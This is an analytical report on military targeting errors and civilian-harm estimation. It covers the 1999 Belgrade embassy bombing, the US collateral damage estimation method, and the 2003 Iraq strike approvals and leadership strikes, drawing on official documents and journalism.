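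He said an accurate database would have exposed the mistake, but that is true only because the wrong building was an embassy. If the officer's lines had led to a furniture factory, even a perfect no-strike list would probably not have revealed the error. Planners can use such a list to check whether a known protected place stands at the coordinates, but not to confirm that the intended target is there.

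Staff at the US European Command compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with information that analysts from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency had put into the database. The mistaken location had already been entered into several databases, so the staff were nearly checking the estimate against itself. Pickering called the process circular. The staff also looked for civilian and diplomatic buildings nearby and found no significant risk.

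**Review in Washington.** The Pentagon's review found nothing that the European one had missed. The New York Times reported that the Joint Chiefs never reviewed the target thoroughly, for reasons it could not establish. Under the normal procedure, several national intelligence agencies should also have evaluated a target developed in Washington. Pickering said that nobody outside the Defense Department examined the file after the European Command submitted it, and that this was a mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit*, published within days of the bombing, had quoted an unnamed US official as saying that the target "followed that procedure".

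At the final approval stage, senior officials asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, how much it mattered to Yugoslavia's war effort and how to limit the damage. According to Hamre, they did not normally question a target's location at this stage. At least one ally did not question it either, so a government's power to veto a target gave little protection against a wrong address. General Jean-Pierre Kelche, France's chief of defence staff, told the New York Times that he had not objected because he understood the target to be an arms storage facility.

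Adding reviewers helps catch a mistake only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss one error in ten. If they work from separate information, all three will miss the same error about once in a thousand times. If they all consult the same wrong entry, they will all miss the error, however many of them there are. Checking several databases did not help either. Pickering said that the agencies had not built the target and no-strike databases independently, so the embassy's old address had spread from one to another.

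### The officer who raised doubts

A CIA analyst with no authority to review targets questioned whether the building was the right one. According to the New York Times, he had heard informally that the directorate was 1,000 yards south of it. Eight days before the strike, he called an official at the mapping agency, who tried but failed to arrange a meeting with the officer who had located the target.

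A few days later the mapping agency gave the analyst six more images, which convinced him the building was not the directorate. He raised this with military officers in Naples, who later said he had not made his questions "sound grave enough to remove the target from the list". Pickering described missed telephone calls and a lack of follow-up, and said the officer was still checking when the bombs fell.

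The analyst's figure of 1,000 yards was about three times the distance Pickering gave, and he never suspected that the building was an embassy. But he was right that it was the wrong building, and his doubts began with information from outside the databases. No one suspended the strike while his question was open, although the intended target was an office block that could have been struck a week later.

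Other people could have supplied similar knowledge. Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* (2001) reports a lawsuit by one of the CIA employees disciplined over the bombing, who said his boss could have prevented it by consulting sources who knew Belgrade firsthand. The employee had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but Pickering had already conceded that nobody familiar with the city took part in the review.

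### Injuries, payments and punishment

Sources agree on the three deaths but not on the number of injured. Pickering gave 20, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* gives 21, and *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a study for the US Congress, gives 27.

The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and called the payment voluntary to avoid accepting legal liability. In December 1999 it agreed to pay a further $28 million for the embassy, subject to approval by Congress. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage protesters had done to US diplomatic buildings in China.

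In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee and warned, reprimanded or similarly penalized six others, including a senior officer and four managers. In the Voice of America report *CIA-Embassy*, Swan (2000) wrote that a lawyer for one of the reprimanded men called them scapegoats for a faulty system. Hamre had also argued that investigators should look first at procedures when people make honest mistakes, but he placed final responsibility on the Defense Department, which had dropped the bombs.

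The ICTY committee thought that the crew bore no responsibility for receiving the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not face criminal charges for relying on wrong information from another agency.

### The dispute over intent

China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan told Pickering so in June 1999. According to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*, China thought the United States must have known where the embassy was. In April 2000, after the CIA had announced its punishments, China again rejected the American account and repeated its demand that the United States punish those responsible.

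The Chinese argument had some force, because many Americans did know where the embassy was. Berwald (2025), in *Discourses of Sociotechnical Error and Accuracy in U.S. and PRC News Media*, recounts a television interview in 2000 in which President Jiang Zemin said that US military technology was too advanced for an error to be believable. This version of the argument was weaker, because accurate bombs do not make the target's address any more reliable.

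In October 1999 two newspapers, Britain's Observer and Denmark's Politiken, reported that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav army communications. Their sources were unnamed NATO officers, most of them European. According to an article on the news site Scoop, one of them, a flight controller in Naples, said that NATO's no-strike map had shown the embassy in the correct place. If he was right, NATO had the correct location, but that alone would not prove intent, because the newspapers also described a separate, American-controlled process for politically sensitive targets, whose planners may have used other data.

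Other reports suggested a possible motive. In June 1999 unnamed Pentagon officials told the New York Times that the bombs had hit the embassy's intelligence-gathering centre. American officials later said they had learned only after the strike that the embassy was China's most important intelligence-collecting post in Europe. FAIR also noted that NATO never bombed the directorate afterwards, despite its supposed value, and that the office that nominated the target was part of the CIA's covert operations branch.

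The US and British governments denied the newspapers' report, and China's ambassador in Belgrade denied that the embassy had relayed Yugoslav signals. The New York Times interviewed more than 30 officials and found no evidence of a deliberate attack, although its foreign editor called the official explanation "bizarre". In Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000), William Arkin, who had investigated civilian deaths in the war for Human Rights Watch, also blamed a CIA error. FAIR objected that he had interviewed only US air staff for an earlier article reaching the same conclusion, even though the accusation came from Europeans.

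Pickering argued that an attack on the embassy would have damaged US relations with China just when Washington needed Chinese support in the UN Security Council to end the war. He also thought a conspiracy was inconceivable because the errors had occurred in separate places, some as early as 1997.

The evidence favours the view that the bombing was a mistake. Intelligence work at the embassy could have been a motive for bombing it, but no named witness or published document shows that anyone decided to. The accident theory accounts for the wrong coordinates, the outdated databases and the analyst's attempts to have the target checked, but it relies heavily on the word of the government under suspicion. The journalists who reported a deliberate attack told the BBC 20 years later that they stood by their story.

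### Did the hunt for targets cause it?

By May NATO needed many more targets than its governments had approved before the war, and the BBC links the CIA's nomination to the search for more. Swan reported that the CIA had been asked to help find targets, while the New York Times found that the Counter-Proliferation Division apparently acted without being asked. Both may be right if a general request to the agency encouraged a small office within it to volunteer a target.

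Lack of time is a poor explanation for the bombing. The CIA had been considering the directorate since March, an officer had located it in mid-April, and the formal recommendation went to military staffs in late April. Reviewers had at least a week, and the target could not move. The officer's method would have been unsuitable even with more time, and the embassy's recorded address had been out of date for almost three years.

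Workload may have mattered more. At the May briefing, intelligence officials said many of the same people had worked on targets in both Iraq and Yugoslavia since November, after several years of budget cuts. One acknowledged a compromise between speed and checking "one more map, one more source". More staff might have kept the databases current and followed up the analyst's calls, but Hamre gave no figures on how much the war had added to reviewers' workloads.

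Hamre also said that this was the only one of about 900 targets that planners had placed in the wrong building. That suggests the pressure for targets did not cause widespread errors of this kind. But investigators had not yet determined the cause of 14 of the 30 incidents of unintended damage he counted.

### Changes to databases and vetting

Within three days of the bombing, Defense Secretary William Cohen announced that the State Department would tell the intelligence agencies whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the mapping agency would develop faster ways to update the no-strike databases. Pickering said the United States would also ask other governments and organisations to help locate places to avoid. One official at the May briefing expected a review by people who had been in the city to become an "iron-clad requirement".

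These measures make the no-strike list more accurate, but most do little to protect an ordinary office or block of flats that an analyst mistakes for a military headquarters. To address that error, Hamre also suggested describing in each target folder how the analyst had located the target, with stricter standards for city offices than for large, distinctive sites such as refineries. He presented this as a possibility still under review, and warned that extra checks had to be balanced against the need for efficiency in wartime.

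Vetting as the Joint Staff described it in 2009 would have covered the directorate's location, but under the 2018 doctrine, commanders have to request it for the riskier targets. They can only do this well if they can tell which files are risky, and in 1999 nothing in the directorate's folder showed that its coordinates were a guess.

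## How planners estimate civilian deaths before a strike

Planners can estimate the danger to civilians by drawing a circle on a map around the point where a bomb should land, then looking for houses inside it. This is quick, but bombs do not spread their effects evenly. A bomb that arrives at an angle throws most of its fragments forwards, and one that bursts underground throws fewer than one that bursts on the surface. A circle wide enough for the worst case therefore includes houses that are in little danger, while a tighter one may leave out a house directly in the bomb's path.

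By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US planners had software that modelled the damage from a particular bomb arriving from a particular direction. It was officially called the Fast Assessment Strike Tool–Collateral Damage, but planners called it "bugsplat" because the predicted damage looked like a squashed insect on the screen. They could change the bomb or the direction of attack and see whether the damage would still reach the house next door. This could protect the family in that house, but it could also allow a strike that a cruder estimate, based on a circle around the target, would have ruled out.

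*Targeting and Collateral Damage* (2003), a set of Pentagon slides from two weeks before the invasion, shows the same kind of adjustment. In its example, a military headquarters stands beside civilian housing that lies within the largest area a weapon might affect. Planners could use a smaller weapon or a different fuse, move the aimpoint, limit the angle of attack, or strike when few people were there. The collateral damage rating then falls from "high" to "low", supposedly without reducing the effect on the headquarters.

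*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set the standard procedure for estimating collateral damage across the US forces. Analysts could follow it with or without software. They represented the area at risk as a circle, using tables that gave different radii for different weapons and fuses. The Joint Chiefs accepted that each added restriction makes an attack more likely to fail and may expose the crew to more danger.

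### Five questions

The analyst's work comes down to five questions:

1. Can we positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could we reduce the danger with a different weapon or method of attack, and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians do we expect to kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive for the military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher level of command?

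A note beside the first question cites recent reports from operations that most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentified targets. The other four questions cannot correct that mistake, because planners answer them on the assumption that the target has been correctly identified. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, staff looked for civilian and diplomatic buildings near the coordinates. They found no significant risk because they thought the embassy was the arms agency they meant to hit.

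### Five levels

To answer the second and third questions, the analyst runs up to four levels of increasingly detailed checks. At each level, the analyst marks out a hazard area around the target and looks for civilians and civilian buildings inside it. If there are none, the rating is "low" and the analysis normally stops. If there are any, the rating is "high" and the target goes to the next level, where tighter limits on the weapon usually shrink the area. The fifth level is the casualty estimate.

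| Level | What the analyst checks | What a "low" rating allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The widest reach of almost any conventional US weapon, measured from the edge of the target site | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The widest reach of guided weapons, usually measured from each aimpoint | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | The reach of a particular warhead and fuse | That warhead, or one with a shorter reach |
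| 4 | How far the blast could damage nearby buildings if the bomb bursts underground or inside the target | That warhead with a delayed fuse, from a stated direction |
| 5 | The number of civilians the strike is likely to kill or injure | A strike within the casualty cut-off value |

The warehouse from the first section has a school two streets away. At level 1 the school is inside the hazard area, so the target goes to level 2. There the analyst measures from the aimpoint instead of the warehouse fence, but the hazard area of the largest guided bomb still includes the school. At level 3 the analyst considers a smaller bomb, whose hazard area ends at the street before the school. The rating is "low", and the commander may use that bomb but not a larger one.

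If the school were next door, the analyst might need level 4. Planners would set the fuse so that the bomb burst inside the warehouse, whose walls would absorb many of the fragments. They would also choose the direction of attack, because bombs tend to land beyond the aimpoint and throw most of their lethal effects forwards. If destroying the target required a bomb that burst on the surface, the analyst would skip level 4 and estimate casualties.

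Unguided bombs scatter too widely to receive a "low" rating at level 2, so they need at least a level 3 check. Cluster weapons cannot go beyond level 3 because unexploded bomblets are dangerous and planners lack ways to reduce that danger.

Some targets need a casualty estimate whatever the results of the earlier checks. They include dual-use sites, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and sites such as chemical plants, where an attack could release a poisonous cloud. The Joint Staff slides of November 2009 give media centres as an example of dual-use sites. Under this procedure, the headquarters of Serbian state television would probably have needed an estimate even if there had been no other buildings nearby.

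A strike rated "low" can still hurt people. For the first three levels, the tables set the radius so that someone standing in the open at its edge, in summer clothing, has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious or fatal wound. Level 4 allows less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings and assumes that civilians are indoors. The Joint Staff slides nevertheless list "no" under casualties for all four levels.

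Suppose 30 people are queuing just outside a level 3 circle, each with a 9 per cent chance of a serious wound. On average, between two and three would be seriously wounded, but the target would be rated "low" and the analyst would not have to estimate casualties. The real danger would often be smaller, because the tables round distances up and assume the least accurate guidance system for each guided warhead.

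### From floor space to casualties

At level 5 the analyst applies one formula to every affected building or outdoor gathering place:

**casualties = affected area in thousands of square feet × people per thousand square feet × casualty factor**

The affected area is the floor space inside the hazard area, counting every storey. Planners take the number of people per thousand square feet from tables that US regional commands keep for their parts of the world. The tables list types of place, such as village houses, apartment blocks, schools and stadiums, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays.

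The casualty factor is the share of those people likely to be killed or injured, and is either 1.0 or 0.25. The analyst uses 1.0 for people outdoors, for dual-use targets and for any building that reaches into the inner half of the hazard radius. The analyst uses 0.25 for a building that reaches only into the outer half, because its walls give some protection and the bomb is farther away.

The analyst adds up the results for all the places and rounds up to the next whole number. The analyst also adds any known human shields whom the enemy has forced to be there and any casualties that specialists predict from a chemical release. The analyst does not count buildings that are shielded from the bomb by other buildings in front of them.

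In an invented example, a four-storey apartment block near a target measures 100 feet by 50, so it has 20,000 square feet of floor space. The whole block lies in the outer half of the hazard area, so the factor is 0.25. The tables give four people per thousand square feet at night and 1.6 by day.

- **Night:** 20 × 4 × 0.25 = 20
- **Day:** 20 × 1.6 × 0.25 = 8

The analyst expects 80 people in the block at night and 32 by day, and assumes that the bomb will kill or injure a quarter of them, which is 20 people at night or 8 by day. If the cut-off value is 10, only the night strike must go to a higher authority. Under the 2009 instruction, a strike above the cut-off needed approval from the Defense Secretary or the President, unless they had delegated the decision.

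The estimate includes the injured, so an estimate of 20 means 20 people killed or injured, although accounts of particular wars often describe the cut-off as a number of deaths.

Small changes can sharply alter the estimate. If one corner of the block reached into the inner half of the radius, the factor would rise from 0.25 to 1.0 and the daytime estimate from 8 to 32. Moving the aimpoint a few feet could therefore change who must approve the strike while hardly changing the danger to the residents. But a smaller bomb or a different aimpoint might also take the block out of the hazard area and make the residents safer.

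### The building that looks empty

The tables describe typical buildings, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff let analysts replace the standard density with better information about a specific building, such as its pattern of life. This makes sense when surveillance shows that a school has closed or that refugees have filled a warehouse, but it also lets one mistaken observation outweigh everything else in the calculation.

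Suppose 80 people are sheltering in an apartment block, afraid to go out. A drone watches the building for an afternoon and sees nobody enter or leave, so the analyst records it as empty.

| Night strike | People assumed inside | Estimate | Above a cut-off of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard density | 80 | 20 | Yes |
| Recorded as empty | 0 | 0 | No |

The officer on the spot can now approve the night strike, even though the bomb, the block and the people in it are the same. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem, because 20 × 0 × 0.25 does equal zero.

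The 2009 instruction required staff to tell the commander the quality of their sources and the assumptions and uncertainties behind the steps they had taken to reduce harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a later edition, adds that analysts who use pattern-of-life data must record it with the estimate. A revised estimate is valid only while the identification and the pattern-of-life data remain valid.

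These rules help an approving officer to ask how long the drone watched and whether it could see the back door. But they do not send the strike to anyone more senior, because referral depends on the estimated number of deaths, not the quality of the evidence. An estimate of zero has the same effect whether it is based on three weeks of observation or an afternoon. Automatic referral ended later, when the cut-off value was removed during the war against ISIS.

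### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several dangers that the method does not cover, mainly people passing through the target area, weapons that malfunction and errors in delivery.

**People passing through** include pedestrians and people in cars, whose presence the analyst cannot predict with reasonable certainty. Analysts should still account for crowds they can foresee, such as rush-hour traffic or spectators at a football match. The passengers on the train that NATO hit on the Grdelica bridge could count as either predictable or unpredictable, depending on whether the planners had a timetable.

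The method assumes that weapons work as designed, so it does not account for malfunctions. A guided bomb with a broken fin may land well outside the hazard area the analyst checked.

The radius allows for ordinary delivery errors, which come from inaccuracy in both the weapon's aim and the target's coordinates. The tables combine the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If 90 per cent of bombs fall within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and the true target is within 8 metres of its coordinates 90 per cent of the time, the combined error is 10 metres, the square root of 36 + 64. The radius does not allow for a crew that changes its method of attack at the last moment or releases a bomb in the wrong place.

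The formal list of exclusions does not include wrong intelligence, but the Joint Chiefs name the quality of intelligence as one of the main reasons an estimate may differ from the result. The allowance for inaccurate coordinates covers errors in measuring a building's position, but not targeting the wrong building, as planners did in Belgrade.

The method also had no figures for the debris that a blast tears from buildings, although troops had seen it cause serious harm. The 2015 edition adds secondary explosions to the exclusions, because analysts cannot consistently predict the effects of a bomb setting off stored ammunition or fuel. In a town where fighters keep explosives in houses, a secondary explosion may be more dangerous than the bomb itself.

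Some attacks require no formal estimate. The 2009 instruction exempted most direct-fire guns and small rockets, including those on aircraft and helicopters. The Joint Chiefs reasoned that the danger from these weapons comes mainly from where the rounds land, not from each round's explosion. Commanders must still consider proportionality, but they have no standard estimate to help them.

The Joint Chiefs warn that a level 5 result should never be presented as an expected "casualty count". The warning is sound because the figure is based on typical population densities and two possible casualty factors. Yet the procedure compares the figure with an exact cut-off, so the difference between 10 and 11 can determine whether a strike goes to Washington.

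### When time is short

A trained analyst can produce an estimate quickly, especially with software. Even so, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2009 that the process should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires" against time-sensitive targets.

Those strikes are still subject to the law and still require an estimate. A commander may wait if the target's identity is uncertain or the expected harm looks excessive. But if the only reason to wait is that the analyst has not finished, the instruction favours going ahead. That can be a poor choice when the analyst is still searching for houses inside the hazard area.

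The 2015 edition extended the rule to any "legal military target". As worded, the rule covers a rocket warehouse, which may still be there next week, as well as a truck leaving it. Under a separate provision in both editions, the method does not limit the right of self-defence.

Staff must normally take a protected place off the no-strike list before forces may attack it. The 2009 instruction also lets the regional command skip that step if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the place for hostile purposes and the need to strike is urgent.

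For dynamic targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2015 also described a "field" estimate. A formal estimate comes from a certified analyst in an operations centre, while a field estimate usually comes from the aircrew, a forward observer or the controller directing aircraft from the ground, often by voice. A field estimate should use the same tables as a formal one, and at least one person in the approval chain should be a certified analyst. The people making field estimates are not normally authorised to use the detailed building checks of level 4.

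The Joint Chiefs call estimating in the field a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. The controller may see the street better than an analyst hundreds of miles away, but have less time to study the buildings and no view of the people inside. The Joint Chiefs ask units to record field estimates for later review. Without these records, investigators may have no written calculation to examine.

Moving targets add another uncertainty because the danger to civilians depends on how close they are to the vehicle when the bomb explodes, and the vehicle may keep moving after an officer approves the strike. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. Analysts can therefore mark the stretches of road where a strike would endanger nearby buildings, and the crew can try to hit the truck outside those stretches.

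### How accurate the estimates are

The Joint Staff described the process in 2009 as rigorous, with computer models of weapon effects backed by tests and observations from combat. Such tests can support estimates of how far a bomb throws its fragments, but not of how many people will be sleeping in an apartment block on a given night.

The 2018 study *Civilian Casualties: We Need Better Estimates—Not Just Better Numbers* found that the formal process for estimating civilian deaths had "never been calibrated with real world data". Larry Lewis, a researcher at the analysis organisation CNA, co-wrote the study. He had also worked on a 2010 Joint Staff study that called for checking the process against real data. The trade publication Defense Daily quoted the 2018 finding as President Joe Biden prepared to take office in January 2021.

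Checking whether estimates are calibrated would mean comparing them with results. Investigators could, for example, take a thousand strikes for which analysts had predicted no casualties and find out how many killed or injured someone. They would need a reliable count of the people harmed, and would learn more about low estimates than high ones, because commanders are less likely to carry out strikes with high estimates.

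The 2018 study noted that the method might overestimate casualties in some situations, in which case better figures would give commanders more freedom to attack. Lewis was more worried about underestimates. He told Defense Daily that there was a "systematic problem" of strikes on buildings causing civilian casualties that the approval process had not anticipated. This suggests investigating strikes on buildings first, but he did not say how often the problem occurred.

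There is also no published measure of how well the newer software works. By 2019, the services had to use a program called the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool, or DCiDE, according to a U.S. Air Force document. The Pentagon had released nothing about whether the tool reduced civilian casualties, and Lewis said that "we don't really have an answer".

### Later editions and current training

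The 2015 edition drew on experience in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya, and on the early fighting against ISIS. It kept the five levels and the formula but changed several rules that affect the result.

The analyst can now rate a target "low" if the estimate is within the cut-off at any suitable time of day. This is the most important change for the apartment block in the earlier example, which would now be rated "low" with the note "Day attack only". The planner can avoid the referral by waiting for morning, when fewer people should be at home. This protects the residents if the daytime estimate is right, but not if a curfew or a battle outside is keeping them indoors.

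Another change lowers some estimates for large dual-use sites. In 2009, analysts counted everyone they expected to find in the building, unless they had a better figure from intelligence. In 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told them to count only the people in the part that the weapon would affect. If a bomb threatened a quarter of a factory with 200 workers spread evenly through it, the estimate would fall from 200 to 50. The smaller count is probably more realistic for a big complex, but a fire or collapse could spread beyond that part.

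The new edition made the direction of attack for guided bombs an optional recommendation rather than a restriction. It also reworded the first of the five questions to make clear that the damage analyst is not mainly responsible for identifying the target. The analyst must confirm that someone else has identified it, and stop if no one has.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used a later edition of the instruction in the war against ISIS. The command told Defense Daily that the method is a process trained analysts carry out with the help of software, not an algorithm or computer program. DCiDE needs an analyst's input, so faster software can shorten the calculation without improving the information about who is in a building.

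The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites an edition from 31 July 2024 and still covers all five levels. The course lasts five days and takes about 40 hours, including reading and preparation. Students must score at least 80 per cent in both a practical and a written examination, and anyone who fails one of them must repeat the whole course. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO centre in Britain use the same material.

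The 2026 course has the same 40 hours and pass mark as in 2009, but the time spent on automated estimation software has fallen from four hours to one. That hour comes after the examinations. The course does not test the material because the schools differ in the software they can run. New analysts therefore qualify by showing that they understand the method, and learn most of what they need to know about the software in their own units.

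In 2009 the examiners accepted a casualty estimate within 10 per cent of the approved answer. This is a useful test of consistency, since two analysts should reach similar figures from the same file. But the approved answer comes from the same tables and formula that students use, so a student can get a perfect score even if the tables are badly wrong about the city where they will work.

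## High-casualty targets and the hunt for leaders in Iraq in 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, and Baghdad fell three weeks later. Lieutenant General T. Michael Moseley of the US Air Force ran the air campaign under General Tommy Franks, the head of US Central Command.

Staff had studied most of the buildings on their target lists for months. If they expected a strike on one to kill many civilians, they sent the request to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The process was faster when they received a report that Saddam Hussein or one of his senior officials was in a particular house. Bombs could then fall within the hour, and staff did not have to ask Rumsfeld even if they expected many civilian deaths.

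### The planned route

Two weeks before the invasion, a Central Command official told reporters that commanders would not face the difficulties they had over Kosovo. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Background Briefing On Targeting* (2003), President George W. Bush, Rumsfeld and Franks had agreed that only "key targets" would be referred to them.

Staff estimated the civilian harm from each planned strike, often many months before the war. Another Central Command official described the next stage in *Off Target*, Human Rights Watch's December 2003 investigation of civilian deaths in the invasion. Planners began with more than 11,000 aimpoints, threw out many, and redesigned the strikes on many others. That left 24 to 28 targets whose estimated civilian harm still worried them. Officers briefed Bush on each target's purpose and how many civilians might die even in the best conditions.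 US forces eventually hit 20 of these targets.

Redesigning a strike could greatly reduce the area it affected. At a press briefing during the war, Major General Stanley McChrystal, then vice director for operations on the Joint Staff, said that a 2,000-pound bomb might have effects out to 600 feet, while a Hellfire missile, with its 40-pound warhead, might reach only 60 or 70 feet (McChrystal 2003, *Coalition Targeting Procedures*). A tenth of the radius means a hundredth of the area, although such a small warhead will not bring down a large building.

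Planners could also look for alternatives to bombing. To stop an ammunition plant in the middle of an industrial complex, they might cut its power, close the road to it or tell its workers to stay home. McChrystal said warnings could also backfire, because an enemy who knows what is coming can move civilians into the building.

### The threshold and the approvals

Air commanders needed Rumsfeld's approval for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. Moseley disclosed the rule in July 2003, when he presented his lessons from the war, and Gordon (2003) reported it in the New York Times article *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*.

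Later accounts word the threshold differently. *Errors Are Seen in Early Attacks on Iraqi Leaders* (Jehl and Schmitt, 2004), also in the New York Times, gives it as "30 more civilians", probably a misprint for "30 or more", which differs from "more than 30" only when the estimate is exactly 30. Human Rights Watch writes of more than 30 "casualties", a word that can include the injured.

The figures change most in a question that Senator John Kerry put to the Pentagon in 2009, which Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) reprints. Kerry cited Gordon's article but put the threshold at 50 deaths and said the approved strikes were each expected to kill "up to 50" civilians. Gordon's article contains neither figure. Someone may have confused the number of strikes with the number of deaths. The better figures are Moseley's, as Gordon reported them: a threshold of more than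 30 expected deaths, more than 50 requests and no refusals.

These requests are also easy to confuse with the 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, which were exempt from the rule.

### What a review means if it refuses nothing

Rumsfeld approved every request, so his review may have been a formality. Moseley did not say whether Rumsfeld questioned any of the requests or attached conditions to them.

The usual reply is that planners had already screened the strikes. They had a reason to redesign or drop a strike that would otherwise have to go to Washington, so the weakest cases may never have reached Rumsfeld. The Central Command official's account of the 11,000 aimpoints is consistent with this explanation, but it does not show how much the rule contributed, because planners would have removed or altered many of those aimpoints under the ordinary estimation procedure, whoever gave final approval.

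The rule could also have encouraged planners to lower an estimate to 30 on paper, for example by making an optimistic assumption about who would be in the building. A list of all the estimates would help to settle this. If unusually many were 29 or 30, planners were probably trying to stay within the limit, and the changes they had made to each strike would show whether the people nearby had become any safer.

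Moseley's total is hard to reconcile with the shorter list that went to Bush. Some targets may have needed several strikes, a high estimate may mean something different in the two accounts, and commanders may not have carried out every strike Rumsfeld approved. If they had, and the estimates had been right, these strikes alone would have killed more than 1,500 people.

Human Rights Watch concluded that planned strikes on fixed targets had apparently caused few civilian casualties, although it did not attempt a full count or identify the strikes Rumsfeld had approved. Some of the casualty estimates made before the strikes may have been too high because they were out of date. Baghdad residents said the presidential palace complex had been deserted for days before it was bombed because officials there expected an attack.

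### What the planned strikes did

Human Rights Watch's *Preplanned Targets*, a chapter of the same investigation, gives examples of careful strikes in crowded districts. At 9 a.m. on 2 April, nine 2,000-pound bombs hit the Baghdad fairgrounds, which Iraq's intelligence service had occupied. A maternity hospital stood about 90 metres away. According to its director, the patients had left two weeks earlier, but a skeleton staff remained and intelligence officers were also working there. The bombs killed one person in the street and injured about 25, mostly with broken glass. The direction of attack seems to have carried most of the blast away from the hospital, and delayed fuses may have contained some of it.

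The chapter credits thorough damage estimates, guided weapons and night attacks with limiting harm to civilians. It also notes that many government buildings stood in high-walled compounds closed to the public. Those walls would have protected civilians under almost any approval process.

Planned strikes on the power supply of Nasiriyya, a city in southern Iraq, harmed civilians indirectly. On 22 March cruise missiles scattered carbon fibres over a transformer station to short-circuit it temporarily, but the short circuit started a fire that destroyed three transformers. An aircraft wrecked equipment at a second station the next day. Nasiriyya had no mains power for 30 days, and the local hospital's director linked the failure of water purification to outbreaks of diarrhoea. A casualty estimate covers only people whom the weapon may kill or injure directly, so it can be zero for a transformer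 station even when a city's water purification depends on it.

### The fast route

Central Command began forming specialist teams in the autumn of 2002, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* (2003). One of them dealt with time-sensitive targets, especially Scud missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft had usually arrived several hours after a Scud launch was detected, and by then the launcher had driven away. Moseley's forces rehearsed a faster response three or four times at an air base in Nevada.

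The commanders defined three kinds of time-sensitive target: leaders, weapons of mass destruction and terrorists. Staff took each target through the six steps of the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the campaign from 19 March to 18 April, lists 156 missions against these targets, with 50 against leaders, 102 against weapons of mass destruction and four against terrorists. Aircraft already in the air flew a further 686 missions against other dynamic targets.

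Commanders decided on these strikes with advice from intelligence officers, operations staff and lawyers. McChrystal said a legal review still took place but was much quicker, and that targets had to meet criteria set in advance.

Officials boasted of the fast route's speed, but they gave the total time from detection to strike, not how long approval took. In one case, an analyst in Virginia spotted a new anti-aircraft missile system in a photograph, and a fighter destroyed it less than an hour later. The strike on al-Mansur, a district of Baghdad, came 45 minutes after the first report that Saddam was there. The bomber needed about 12 of those minutes to fly its mission, which left staff at most about 33 minutes to interpret the intelligence, plan the attack, estimate the harm, take legal advice and get a decision.

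Current and former military officials told Jehl and Schmitt that the 30-death rule did not apply to time-sensitive strikes, which included all strikes on leaders. A Pentagon source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had not prepared adequate damage estimates for all the leadership strikes because it believed there was too little time.

### Fifty strikes on leaders

The 50 strikes were aimed at no fewer than 13 senior Iraqis and killed none of them. Human Rights Watch investigated four in detail.

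| Place and date | Intended target | Weapons | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora Farms, Baghdad, 20 March | Saddam Hussein and his sons | Four 2,000-pound bombs and 30 to 40 cruise missiles | 1 |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra, 5 April | General Ali Hassan al-Majid | Two guided bombs, probably of 500 pounds | 17 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad, 7 April | Saddam Hussein and one or both sons | Four 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs | About 18 |
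| Al-Karrada, Baghdad, 8 April | Watban Ibrahim, Saddam's half-brother | Two guided bombs | 6 |

**Dora Farms.** The war began before dawn, at 3:15 a.m. according to Human Rights Watch, with an attack on a farm in southern Baghdad. An Iraqi agent had reported by satellite phone that Saddam was there, and the CIA considered the report highly credible. Bush himself ordered the strike, starting the war earlier than planned.

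The agent described Saddam's shelter with the Arabic word *manzul*, which can mean a place of refuge. A CIA officer in northern Iraq translated it as "bunker", so the Air Force relied mainly on bombs built to penetrate deep underground. Inspectors found after the war that the farm had no bunker. Officials told Jehl and Schmitt that Saddam may have been above ground in a house that the attack left standing. The CIA still thought in 2004 that he had probably been at the farm, while Human Rights Watch said faulty intelligence had placed him there. The attack killed one civilian and wounded 14.

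At about 5:20 a.m. on 5 April, US aircraft attacked a house in a residential part of Basra, Iraq's main southern city. The target was al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali" for his part in gassing Iraqi Kurds in 1988. A neighbour said the first bomb landed in a road a few hundred metres away, and a crater there supports this account. The second bomb destroyed the house and the homes on either side. Seven members of one family died in one of the neighbouring homes, and ten members of another family died in the other, where they were sheltering in a reinforced-concrete room.

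Two days later Rumsfeld announced that "the reign of terror of Chemical Ali has come to an end". Coalition forces captured al-Majid alive in August. The neighbours denied he had ever been in the house, although one said Iraqi intelligence officers had been staying there.

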